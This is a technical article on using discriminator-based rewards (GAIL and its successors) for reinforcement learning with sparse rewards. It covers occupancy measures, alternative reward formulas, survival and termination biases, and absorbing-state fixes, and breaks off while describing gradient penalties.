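# Discriminator rewards for reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, compared with reward shaping

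## The problem of rare rewards and the basic idea

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the environment sometimes returns a number, the reward, that measures how well the agent is doing. Learning tends to go well when informative rewards come often, but in many tasks they are rare. A robot arm may receive a reward only when it touches its target, and a program learning a board game may receive one only when the game ends. A discriminator reward is one way to give the agent more frequent feedback. Engineers train a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from some reference behaviour, such as recordings of an expert. The agent then receives a reward at every step that depends on how much the classifier's output favours the reference.

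### Ten moves to the goal

In a simple example, an agent moves through a winding corridor, one cell wide, on a grid. The goal is ten moves from the start. Each attempt lasts ten moves, and then the agent returns to the start. The agent's current cell is the *state*. The four moves north, south, east and west are the *actions*, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, written π, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. An untrained agent might give each move a probability of one quarter in every state. Each attempt produces a *trajectory*, which is its sequence of states and actions.

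The environment pays 1 when the agent enters the goal and 0 at every other step. This is the *task reward*, the reward that defines success. The agent's objective is to make its *return* as large as possible on average, the return being the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. In the standard form, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out with many small gridworld examples, it is

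G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a perfect run through the corridor has a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 measured from the start and 1 from the last cell before the goal. Every other run has a return of 0.

A reward of this kind is *sparse*, meaning it is zero or uninformative at nearly every step. Only one of the 4¹⁰ possible ten-move sequences reaches the goal in time, so random play succeeds about once in 1,048,576 attempts. An untrained agent has a 39% chance of failing every one of its first million attempts.

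Nothing useful happens in the meantime. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. If every return so far is 0, the expected return is 0 as well, no attempt stands out, and the update is zero. Methods that estimate the value of each action are stuck too. They correct an estimate by the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the next step, minus the current estimate, and here that comes to 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0. (Neural networks start from random estimates and not from zeros, so their early updates are not exactly zero, but they carry no information about the goal either.)

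Now suppose the agent received a reward after every correct move. It would need about four tries to find the right move in each of the ten cells, or about forty in all. The number of tries is then a sum of ten fours instead of a product, which is why researchers put so much effort into making rewards denser.

The stall also occurs in less artificial tasks. In *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, Kang, Jie and Feng (2018) used eight control tasks with sparse rewards. Most of these tasks normally give a reward at every step, but the researchers made the rewards less frequent. In one task the agent earned 1 only for reaching the final state, and in several others it earned 1 each time a simulated robot had moved forward by a set distance. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, failed on every task except Half Cheetah, a running robot whose attempts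 never end early, so even random motion can eventually move it forward. Even there, TRPO began to improve only after about 400 rounds of training. Kang and colleagues attributed the failures to undirected exploration, since methods like TRPO try new actions only by adding random noise to what they already do.

A gridworld with lava gives a cleaner comparison, because only the timing of the reward changes. In *DIRECT*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023) subtracted 1 point from their agent's score for each step, added 50 for reaching the target and subtracted 50 for touching lava. When the agent received these rewards at each step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common policy-gradient algorithm, found the best route within about 200,000 steps. When the agent received the total only at the end of the attempt, PPO and three other existing algorithms averaged about −100, the score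 for wandering until the 100-step limit. They did not even learn to walk into the nearest lava, which would have ended the attempt sooner and given a higher score.

### Finding a success and learning from it

Rare rewards cause two problems. The first is *exploration*, or reaching a success at all. The second is *credit assignment*, or working out which of the agent's many steps led to the success. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961.

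With a ten-move limit, the corridor is almost purely an exploration problem, because a run that reaches the goal contains no wasted moves and every move in it deserves credit. With a hundred-move limit, random play reaches the goal in more than a quarter of attempts, but a typical successful run also contains dozens of bumps into walls and steps backwards. The single reward of 1 at the end doesn't distinguish these from the moves that helped reach the goal.

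*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) distinguishes exploration from credit assignment using the example of an agent that must pick up a key that later opens a door with a reward behind it. Exploration has to produce the first successful run by luck and then keep producing more. Credit assignment has to work out which actions led to the reward. Most learning methods give more credit to steps shortly before the reward, so walking to the door gets a good deal of credit and picking up the key, which happened long before, gets little. According to the survey, it is an open question what share of runs must succeed before a method starts to converge on a good policy. Standard algorithms often fail to learn reliably from a few isolated successes, and they do much better when training replays those successes more often. A discriminator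 is another way to learn more from a few successful runs.

Pignatelli and colleagues also object to treating sparse and delayed rewards as the same thing. When rewards are delayed, the agent's actions always affect the outcome, but the effect shows late. Rewards are sparse if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. By that standard, the lava gridworld is mostly a case of delay, because even failures can be ranked. An attempt that ends in lava after five steps scores better than one that wanders for a hundred. In the ten-move corridor, all failures score 0, so they cannot be ranked. This difference matters a good deal for any method that builds its reference from the agent's own better attempts.

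### The loop

A discriminator reward adds a second source of feedback without changing the environment. It requires reference trajectories, for instance from an expert who has walked the corridor. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record the agent's trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator D on a mixture of agent samples and reference samples, with the label 1 for the reference and 0 for the agent.
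3. Use D to score every step that the agent took, and turn each score into a reward.
4. Update the policy on those rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and go back to step 1.

D is a probability. For a given state and action, it estimates how likely it is that the sample came from the reference and not from the agent. (Some papers print the labels the other way round, including the one that introduced the method to imitation learning, as Santana points out.)

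Suppose the correct move in the first cell of the corridor is east. The expert always goes east, and the untrained agent does so a quarter of the time. If the training data contain 100 samples from each in that cell, 125 show a move east, and 100 of those are the expert's. A well-fitted discriminator therefore outputs 0.8 for east and 0 for the other three moves. After one round of training, the agent has useful feedback about its first move without ever having seen the goal. As it goes east more reliably, it spends more time in the second cell, where the same thing happens, and so on down the corridor. Learning therefore doesn't depend on the small chance of guessing every move correctly in one run.

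The discriminator's scores change as the agent improves. Once the agent always goes east, the data contain 100 moves east from both the agent and the expert, and the discriminator's output for that move falls to 0.5. Santana gives an example with whole trajectories. The agent's trajectory first scores 0.3 and the expert's scores 0.9. A policy update raises the agent's score to 0.7, and retraining the discriminator on the new behaviour lowers it to 0.5. This changing reward distinguishes the method from most other uses of reinforcement learning and causes a fair share of its problems.

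In the lava gridworld with the late reward, Altmann and colleagues trained an agent on a discriminator's output alone, using the agent's own best earlier attempts as the reference. All eight runs came close to the best possible return within 650,000 steps, while the four other algorithms still had returns near −100. When the reward came at every step, the discriminator slowed learning, and their agent needed about 350,000 steps compared with PPO's 200,000. These results come from one small environment, but they are what one would expect if the discriminator helps by supplying feedback that the task reward lacks.

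The two main alternatives to discriminator rewards are reward shaping and reward models. In reward shaping, an engineer writes an extra reward by hand, such as a bonus for every step that brings the agent nearer to its target, which often requires knowledge of the task. A reward model is a learned function, usually trained on human preferences or labels of success and failure. It scores how good a piece of behaviour is, regardless of what the behaviour resembles.

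### From images to imitation to sparse rewards

The discriminator comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other: a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does. They proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the contest has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The corridor agent that has learned to go east is a small example of this solution.

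*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the scheme to behaviour, with an agent's policy in place of the generator and an expert's trajectories in place of the images. The method, usually called GAIL, trains the agent to visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert, equally often. Across nine simulated control tasks, it generally needed little expert data. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and a simulated humanoid matched its expert exactly with every dataset size tested. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the experts by reinforcement learning.

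That work assumed that the agent had no task reward at all, so it did not address sparse rewards. Two papers made the connection in 2018. Kang and colleagues kept the sparse task reward and added the discriminator's reward to it, so that a few demonstrations could guide exploration. Guo, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning*, removed the need for an expert. Their agent stores the attempts that earned the highest returns so far and uses them as the reference. They argued that a discriminator can supply intermediate rewards along a good trajectory even when the environment's own reward is late or rare. These methods all descend from GAIL, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, still treat as the seminal work behind the adversarial methods they survey.

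### What resemblance leaves out

None of the four steps of the loop refers to the goal. The discriminator's only information about the task comes from the reference trajectories, so if the agent reaches the goal, it is because those trajectories reach it. If the expert in a larger grid always looked into a side room on the way, the reference data would contain many visits to that room, and the discriminator would score a step into it as highly as a step towards the goal.

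This is not a defect when imitation is the goal, since, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note, an imitating agent is not generally supposed to outperform its expert. It is more serious for someone who has a task to solve and turned to a discriminator only because the task reward was too rare to learn from. When Kang and colleagues gave GAIL a single mediocre demonstration of Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, its performance settled at the level of that demonstration. The agent built by Guo and colleagues uses the task reward to decide which attempts to store, but in the basic version of the method its policy maximises the discriminator's reward and not the environment's.

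Every version of the method rewards the agent for resembling examples, so for each one we need to ask what the agent optimises and how far that can differ from the task.

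## How a discriminator's output becomes a reward

A discriminator compares how often the agent does something with how often the reference does it. We therefore need a way to count visits in order to define what the agent optimises.

### Counting visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that an agent meets while following it. Ho and Ermon write it as

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

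Here P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and a visit at step t has weight γᵗ. In the ten-move corridor with γ = 0.9, a perfect run gives the first cell a weight of 1 and the tenth 0.39, which are 15% and 6% of the total weight of 6.51. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe the idea more simply, as the frequency of each state-action pair over infinitely many trajectories. The examples below also use plain frequencies.

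The occupancy measure is useful because it determines a policy's expected return, which for any reward function r(s, a) is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) × r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every such reward function, even one that nobody has written down. An agent that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as an expert will do as well as the expert at the expert's task. It will also match the expert's policy, at least in the states that the expert visits, because dividing ρ_π(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives π(a|s).

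In a large task nobody can compute these frequencies directly. A classifier gets round the problem because it needs only samples.

### The best possible discriminator

Engineers usually train the discriminator on the *cross-entropy loss*. For each sample, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gave to the correct label. With equal numbers of reference and agent samples, the loss is

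L(D) = −E_ref[log D(s, a)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E_ref and E_agent are averages over the two sets of samples. An output of 0.5 costs 0.69 whatever the label. An output of 0.01 for a sample that really came from the reference costs 4.6.

Now take a single state-action pair, which makes up a share p_ref of the reference samples and p_agent of the agent's. It contributes −p_ref log D − p_agent log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_ref / D = p_agent / (1 − D), and therefore

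D* = p_ref / (p_ref + p_agent)

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for generated images, and nothing in the proof depends on what the samples are. Rearranging gives D* / (1 − D*) = p_ref / p_agent. Taking logarithms,

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(p_ref / p_agent)

The left side is the *log-odds* of the discriminator's output, and the right side is the log of the *density ratio*, which compares how common the pair is in the two sets. The discriminator therefore recovers the ratio without estimating either distribution separately. The equation assumes equal numbers of agent and reference samples. With twice as many agent samples, every log-odds score falls by log 2, or about 0.69.

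In practice, the discriminator is a neural network fitted to a limited number of samples, and its output only approximates D*, the ideal discriminator described above.

### Three formulas

Suppose a state-action pair makes up 30% of the reference steps and 10% of the agent's. The best discriminator outputs 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the log-odds are log 3, or 1.10. If the agent learns to visit the pair in 30% of its steps, D falls to 0.5 and the log-odds fall to 0. If it overshoots to 60%, the log-odds become negative. Two other formulas are common, and the table gives all three for the same pair.

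| Agent's share of visits (reference: 30%) | D | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.39 | −0.29 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.41 | −1.10 |

The log-odds reward comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a successor to GAIL with a specially structured discriminator. GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D) when its labels are swapped to match the convention here. The origin of log D is less clear. *DiffAIL* (2023) attributes it to GAIL, but Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, called it a natural choice that they had not seen in the literature.

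All three formulas rise with D, so for a given discriminator they rank state-action pairs in the same order. They differ in sign, which biases the agent towards longer or shorter attempts, and in the objective that training optimises. For the log-odds, the average reward over the agent's steps is the sum of ρ_agent × log(ρ_ref / ρ_agent). This is the negative of the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) of the agent's distribution from the reference's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical. The GAIL formula corresponds to the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two.

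With a perfect discriminator, the KL version gives an infinite penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2. In tests on ten simulated control tasks, Orsini and colleagues found that the log-odds reward worked best when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and −log(1 − D) worked best when they came from people. They suspected that the bounded penalty helped because their agents could not match the people exactly, since a person could stop once the door was open or the nail was in, but the agent always had to continue for 200 steps. They had only two tasks with human data, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

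The table also shows why the discriminator needs retraining. If D stayed at 0.75, the agent would receive a reward of 1.10 each time it visited the pair, and it would gain by visiting far more than 30% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that training converges therefore assumes small updates, with an optimal discriminator after each one. They found that full retraining required too much computation, so they took one discriminator step for each generator step.

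### Why the score has to be a reward

In image generation, the generator's picture goes directly into the discriminator. Both are neural networks, so we can calculate how each generator weight affects the discriminator's output and use this gradient to improve the generator. As Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, GAIL gives the policy a reward instead of this gradient.

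The environment lies between the policy and the discriminator. The laws of physics or the rules of a game determine how an action leads to the next state, and the agent can try actions but has no formula to differentiate. In the corridor, the actions are also discrete, so the agent cannot change an action slightly and measure the effect on D.

A policy gradient avoids the problem. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on the policy's weights θ, so the unknown environment terms disappear on differentiation. What remains is

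∇J = E_π[∇ log π(a|s) × Q(s, a)]

where J is the expected return and Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of the discriminator's scores from that step onwards. This is the ordinary policy-gradient update with the discriminator's scores in place of the task reward, and it needs only samples. The price is a noisy gradient. Ho and Ermon used TRPO because it limits how far each update can move the policy.

### Matching states as well as actions

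Because Q adds up later scores, an action gets credit for the states it leads to. *Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, does not assign this kind of credit. It uses the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the state, without interacting with the environment.

Cloning works well as long as the agent stays in states the expert visited. But a policy that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake over a hundred steps, and a mistake can put the agent in a state that appears in no demonstration. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) explains that a cloned policy has no way to learn how to recover from such a state.

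An agent rewarded by a discriminator learns to return to the expert's path after straying, although no expert demonstrated this. Suppose the agent is one cell off the path, and the discriminator outputs 0.05 for every action there, a log-odds score of −2.94. All four moves get the same immediate score, but the total depends on where the agent goes next. If it stays off the path indefinitely at −2.94 per step, the discounted scores add up to −29.4 at γ = 0.9. If it steps back onto a path it already follows as often as the expert does, the later scores are 0 and the total is −2.94.

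Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether this explains the advantage over cloning. The methods also differ because cloning minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which favours covering everything the expert does over concentrating on its most typical behaviour. They therefore built a discriminator method that uses cloning's direction but still matches states, and compared all three methods on simulated control tasks with varying numbers of demonstrations. They concluded that matching states contributed most to the advantage. Their new method uses a fourth reward formula, −h·eʰ, where h is the log-odds. Orsini and colleagues later found that this formula performed much worse than the other three, probably because the exponential can become very large, so it is a rather unreliable way to make the comparison. The reasoning about recovery doesn't depend on that comparison.

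### GAIL

Ho and Ermon arrived at the method from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. They proved that the two stages together are equivalent to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The measure of closeness depends on the penalty that the designer puts on complicated reward functions. With no penalty, the match has to be exact, which is useless in a large environment because a finite set of demonstrations omits most state-action pairs and the agent would have to avoid all of them. Earlier methods scaled well, but they allowed only weighted sums of chosen features as rewards, so they generally could not reproduce the expert's behaviour unless someone had chosen the right features.

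GAIL uses a penalty between these extremes, which turns the problem into a game. In the convention used here, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

E_ref[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(a|s), and a positive λ encourages the agent to vary its actions. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except one. The first two terms are the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. With the best discriminator, they equal twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus log 4.

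In the earlier example, suppose there are only two pairs. The first makes up 30% of the reference and 10% of the agent's steps, and the second makes up 70% and 90%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.03, out of a possible 0.69. The best discriminator has a loss of 1.32, against 1.39 for one that always outputs 0.5. So one pair can have a reward of 1.10 even when the two distributions are hard to tell apart overall.

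Ho and Ermon trained experts with TRPO on the true rewards of their nine tasks and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They gave the imitators between 1 and 10 trajectories on three classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and between 4 and 25 on most of the others. For the humanoid task, which has 376 numbers in each observation, they gave 80 to 240. The table shows some of the average scores; higher is better.

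| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Half Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half Cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
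| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's lead over behavioral cloning is largest when demonstrations are few, except on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations on Reacher, GAIL scored worse than random actions, which averaged −43. Adding the entropy term raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's.

The design favoured GAIL by keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration. Kostrikov and colleagues, who repeated the set-up, note that this was meant to make imitation harder, and they report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full trajectories. The results therefore support discriminators when expert data are scarce and practice in the environment is easy to get, and are weaker evidence in other cases.

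Ho and Ermon's settings require 25 million environment steps for Hopper and 75 million for the humanoid, which is a lot for a physical robot. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on average by storing old experience and reusing it to train both the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of the agent's past policies instead of its current policy, so the agent is no longer strictly guaranteed to match the expert. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* makes this objection, but reusing old experience worked well in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments.

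Orsini and colleagues then tested more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents. Again, algorithms that reuse old experience needed far fewer steps. Regularising the discriminator (restricting it so that it doesn't fit the training samples too closely) also helped on the harder tasks. Standard techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did nearly as well as the best specialised method.

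In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Chirra, Teoh and colleagues searched automatically for a better reward formula. They had a language model propose 200 formulas, trained a policy with each on a small version of the game Space Invaders, and kept those whose policies came closest to the expert. The best formula was 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), where x is the log-odds and sigmoid(x) is D. For the three rows of the earlier example it gives 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. Its normalised return on Space Invaders was 12.5% above GAIL's, and it also did better on average across tasks not used in the search. Chirra and colleagues think it helps that the reward stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for behaviour typical of a random policy, which GAIL's formula still rewards. However, no convergence theory supports the formula, and GAIL did better under two of the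 five regularisation settings they tried.

### Learning from states alone

Demonstrations don't always include actions. A video of a person opening a door shows where the hand is, but not the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) therefore gives the discriminator two successive states, s and s′, instead of a state and an action. The agent then tries to make each transition as often as the expert does.

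Matching the expert's transitions constrains the agent less than matching the expert's actions. In the corridor, bumping into the north or south wall leaves the agent where it was, so a discriminator that receives only states cannot tell the two actions apart. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the agent to have the same effect on the environment as the expert, whatever actions it takes.

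Leaving out the actions seems to do little harm in practice. In simulated tasks with precise state measurements, their agent performed about as well as GAIL, which had the actions. When both the demonstrations and the agent's observations were images, it fell short of the expert. But it matched an agent that TRPO had trained on the true reward from the same kind of images, so the shortfall probably came from the images and not from the missing actions. Orsini and colleagues also found state-only demonstrations almost as good as those with actions, and on the door task with human data the agents did better when the discriminator ignored the actions.

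The reference can be written by hand instead of coming from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues specified which states a simulated pushing arm should visit and how often, and trained policies to match that distribution without demonstrations or a task reward.

### What "dense" means

Discriminator rewards are dense because every step gets a value, whether or not the attempt solves the task. In the corridor, a run that stops three cells short of the goal gets ten values, and so does a perfect run. When the task reward is sparse, mixing expert steps into the policy's training experience often helps. Orsini and colleagues found that this added very little with a discriminator, and one reason they suggest is that its rewards are not sparse.

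However, these values measure resemblance to the expert, not progress toward the goal, as with the expert's detour into a side room. Orsini and colleagues describe human demonstrators who pause to think before they act. If pauses make up 30% of the human's steps and 10% of the agent's, the log-odds formula gives the agent 1.10 for each pause. The scores also don't rise as the agent approaches the goal. Once the agent matches the expert in the first nine cells of the corridor, a correct move in the ninth cell earns 0, the same as in the first.

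The values also stop being informative once the two distributions match. D is then 0.5 for every pair, so each formula gives a constant reward (0, 0.69 or −0.69). If all attempts have the same length, every policy earns the same return, and the policy gradient averages to zero. This is harmless if the reference always solves the task. But if the reference reaches the goal in 60% of its attempts, an agent that matches it will also succeed 60% of the time, and the discriminator's reward will not favor its successes over its failures. Any further improvement has to come from the task reward or a better reference.

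## How discriminator rewards go wrong

### Attempts of different lengths

If attempts can end early, even a constant reward affects what the agent learns. With a reward of 0.69 at every step, the agent does best by making the attempt last, and with −0.69 it does best by ending it. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it biases the agent towards long attempts (*survival bias*), while log D is never positive, so it biases the agent towards short ones (*termination bias*). The proof that these rewards make the agent match the reference assumes attempts of equal length, as Orsini and colleagues point out.

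Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with two ordinary states and a goal. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can move to the goal, which ends the attempt, or back to state 1. The expert goes straight from 1 to 2 to the goal. Suppose the agent turns back once, so that its route is 1, 2, 1, 2, goal. The best discriminator then gives these scores:

| Move | Expert's share of steps | Agent's share of steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
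|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2 to goal | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 1.099 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

(The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two rewards because it uses base-10 logarithms. The comparison comes out the same way.) With γ = 0.99, the returns are

Expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

Agent: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

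The agent earns more reward than the expert by walking in a circle. The expert's route would earn more only if the discount factor γ were below about 0.73, and most researchers use values close to 1.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't reliably fix this. If the agent circles forever, the move from 1 to 2 still makes up half of its steps, so the reward for that move stays at 0.693. Circling from state 2 is then worth 34.5 in total, while moving to the goal would be worth only 6.9 even if the discriminator were 99.9% sure that the move came from the expert. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show more generally, in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, that if every expert action earns the same positive reward and every other action earns 0, looping just before the goal beats finishing whenever γ is at least 0.618.

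Termination bias can be just as strong. Suppose a simulated robot copies an expert perfectly for 1,000 steps. D is 0.5 at each step, so the reward, log D, is −0.69 per step, and the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is −69. A robot that thrashes and falls over after ten steps might have a D of 0.01, which gives a reward of −4.6 per step. Its discounted total is −44, which is higher than the total for copying the expert perfectly.

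In some tasks the bias happens to help, which can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every input on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose attempt ends when it falls. The agent received a reward of 0.69 per step and no information about the expert. It still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning.

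Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small gridworlds. In two of them, an empty room and a room with a locked door, only reaching the goal ends the attempt before the time limit. In each of the other three, a mistake also ends the attempt: opening the wrong one of four doors, opening a blue door before a red one, or stepping into lava. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

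| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward for the ending | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

With −log(1 − D), the agents wandered until time ran out. With log D, an agent could solve the empty room every time without a trained discriminator, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points.

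### Learning what an ending is worth

Both biases arise because the usual set-up counts everything after the end of an attempt as 0. Zero is the worst possible score if all rewards are positive and the best if all are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore add an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that the agent enters when an attempt ends and never leaves. They add it to the expert's trajectories as well as the agent's, and the discriminator learns a score for it as for any other state. In practice this takes one extra input, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. The return from the last real step becomes

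r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

In the three-state example, suppose we add one absorbing step to each trajectory. This step makes up a third of the expert's steps and a fifth of the agent's, so D is 0.625 and the reward is 0.98. The move to the goal has the same shares and the same reward, and the move from 1 to 2 now has a reward of 0.61. The expert's return is 97.7 and the looping agent's is 96.4. Looping no longer gives a higher return, because it only delays the steady reward that follows the goal.

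Kostrikov and colleagues combined absorbing states with the reuse of old experience in Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations recorded from people in virtual reality. The agent failed completely with −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, while DAC learned quickly. DAC's tenfold reduction in environment steps compared with GAIL came from reusing experience, not from the absorbing state. Without this reuse, Jena and colleagues' version of DAC learned more slowly than the simpler methods, perhaps because it also had to learn the value of the absorbing state.

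Their version also did badly where an attempt could end in several ways, as the last row of the table shows. All endings lead to the same absorbing state. In the example above, that state is worth about 97 points, while a wrong final move loses at most about 1, so errors in the agent's value estimates can easily hide the difference. With four doors, the agent succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as opening a door at random.

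### Are neutral formulas neutral?

The log-odds formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, so Jena and colleagues call it neutral. If an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R, a loop's losses offset its gains, and finishing is better than looping for every discount factor γ. The log-odds formula had the best success rate, or tied for it, in all five gridworlds.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found almost the opposite. It compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, using PPO and five expert trajectories. The table shows four of the formulas, on a scale where 1 is about the expert's level.

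| Reward | Ant | Bipedal Walker | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought, but the results are better explained by the choice of tasks. In Half Cheetah and Reacher, every attempt has the same length, and all eight formulas did about equally well. In the other four tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls, so a bonus for staying in the environment also rewards doing the task.

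The log-odds formula probably failed there because it penalizes the agent early in training. As Kostrikov and colleagues explain, an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so nearly all of its scores are negative and it learns to end the attempt. When D is 0.1, for example, each step scores −2.2. The learning algorithm also matters. On Bipedal Walker, the log-odds formula worked very well once Wang replaced PPO with an algorithm that reuses old experience.

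Orsini and colleagues' much larger study supports this reading. On tasks with attempts of varying length, −log(1 − D) performed far better than the other rewards, but adding an absorbing state removed this advantage. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitating the expert.

A simpler remedy is to make every attempt the same length. Chirra and colleagues did this for their simulated robots, using 1,000 steps per attempt. Fixed lengths made performance much worse on small video games, so they let the length vary there.

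### A discriminator that wins too easily

Suppose a robot hand has to touch a button, and the expert's demonstrations all stay within a centimetre of it. An untrained agent keeps its hand 50 centimetres away, and a slightly better agent keeps it 10 centimetres away. The expert never visits either position, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0 for both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then at its maximum of 0.69 for both agents, and the reward, −log(1 − D), is 0. This reward is as uninformative as the sparse task reward it was meant to replace. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) raises this objection to the whole family of methods and adds that agents are far from expert behaviour for most of their training.

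A real discriminator is smooth, unlike the ideal one, so it often gives the nearer position a slightly higher score. The agent learns from this difference in score, which becomes less reliable as the discriminator separates the two sets more confidently. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) note in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that nearly all the proposed remedies either weaken the discriminator or make its task harder.

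The best-known remedy is the *gradient penalty*. Engineers take points part of the way between an expert sample and an agent sample and measure how steeply the discriminator's output changes there. They then add a penalty to its loss,

λ × (steepness − k)²

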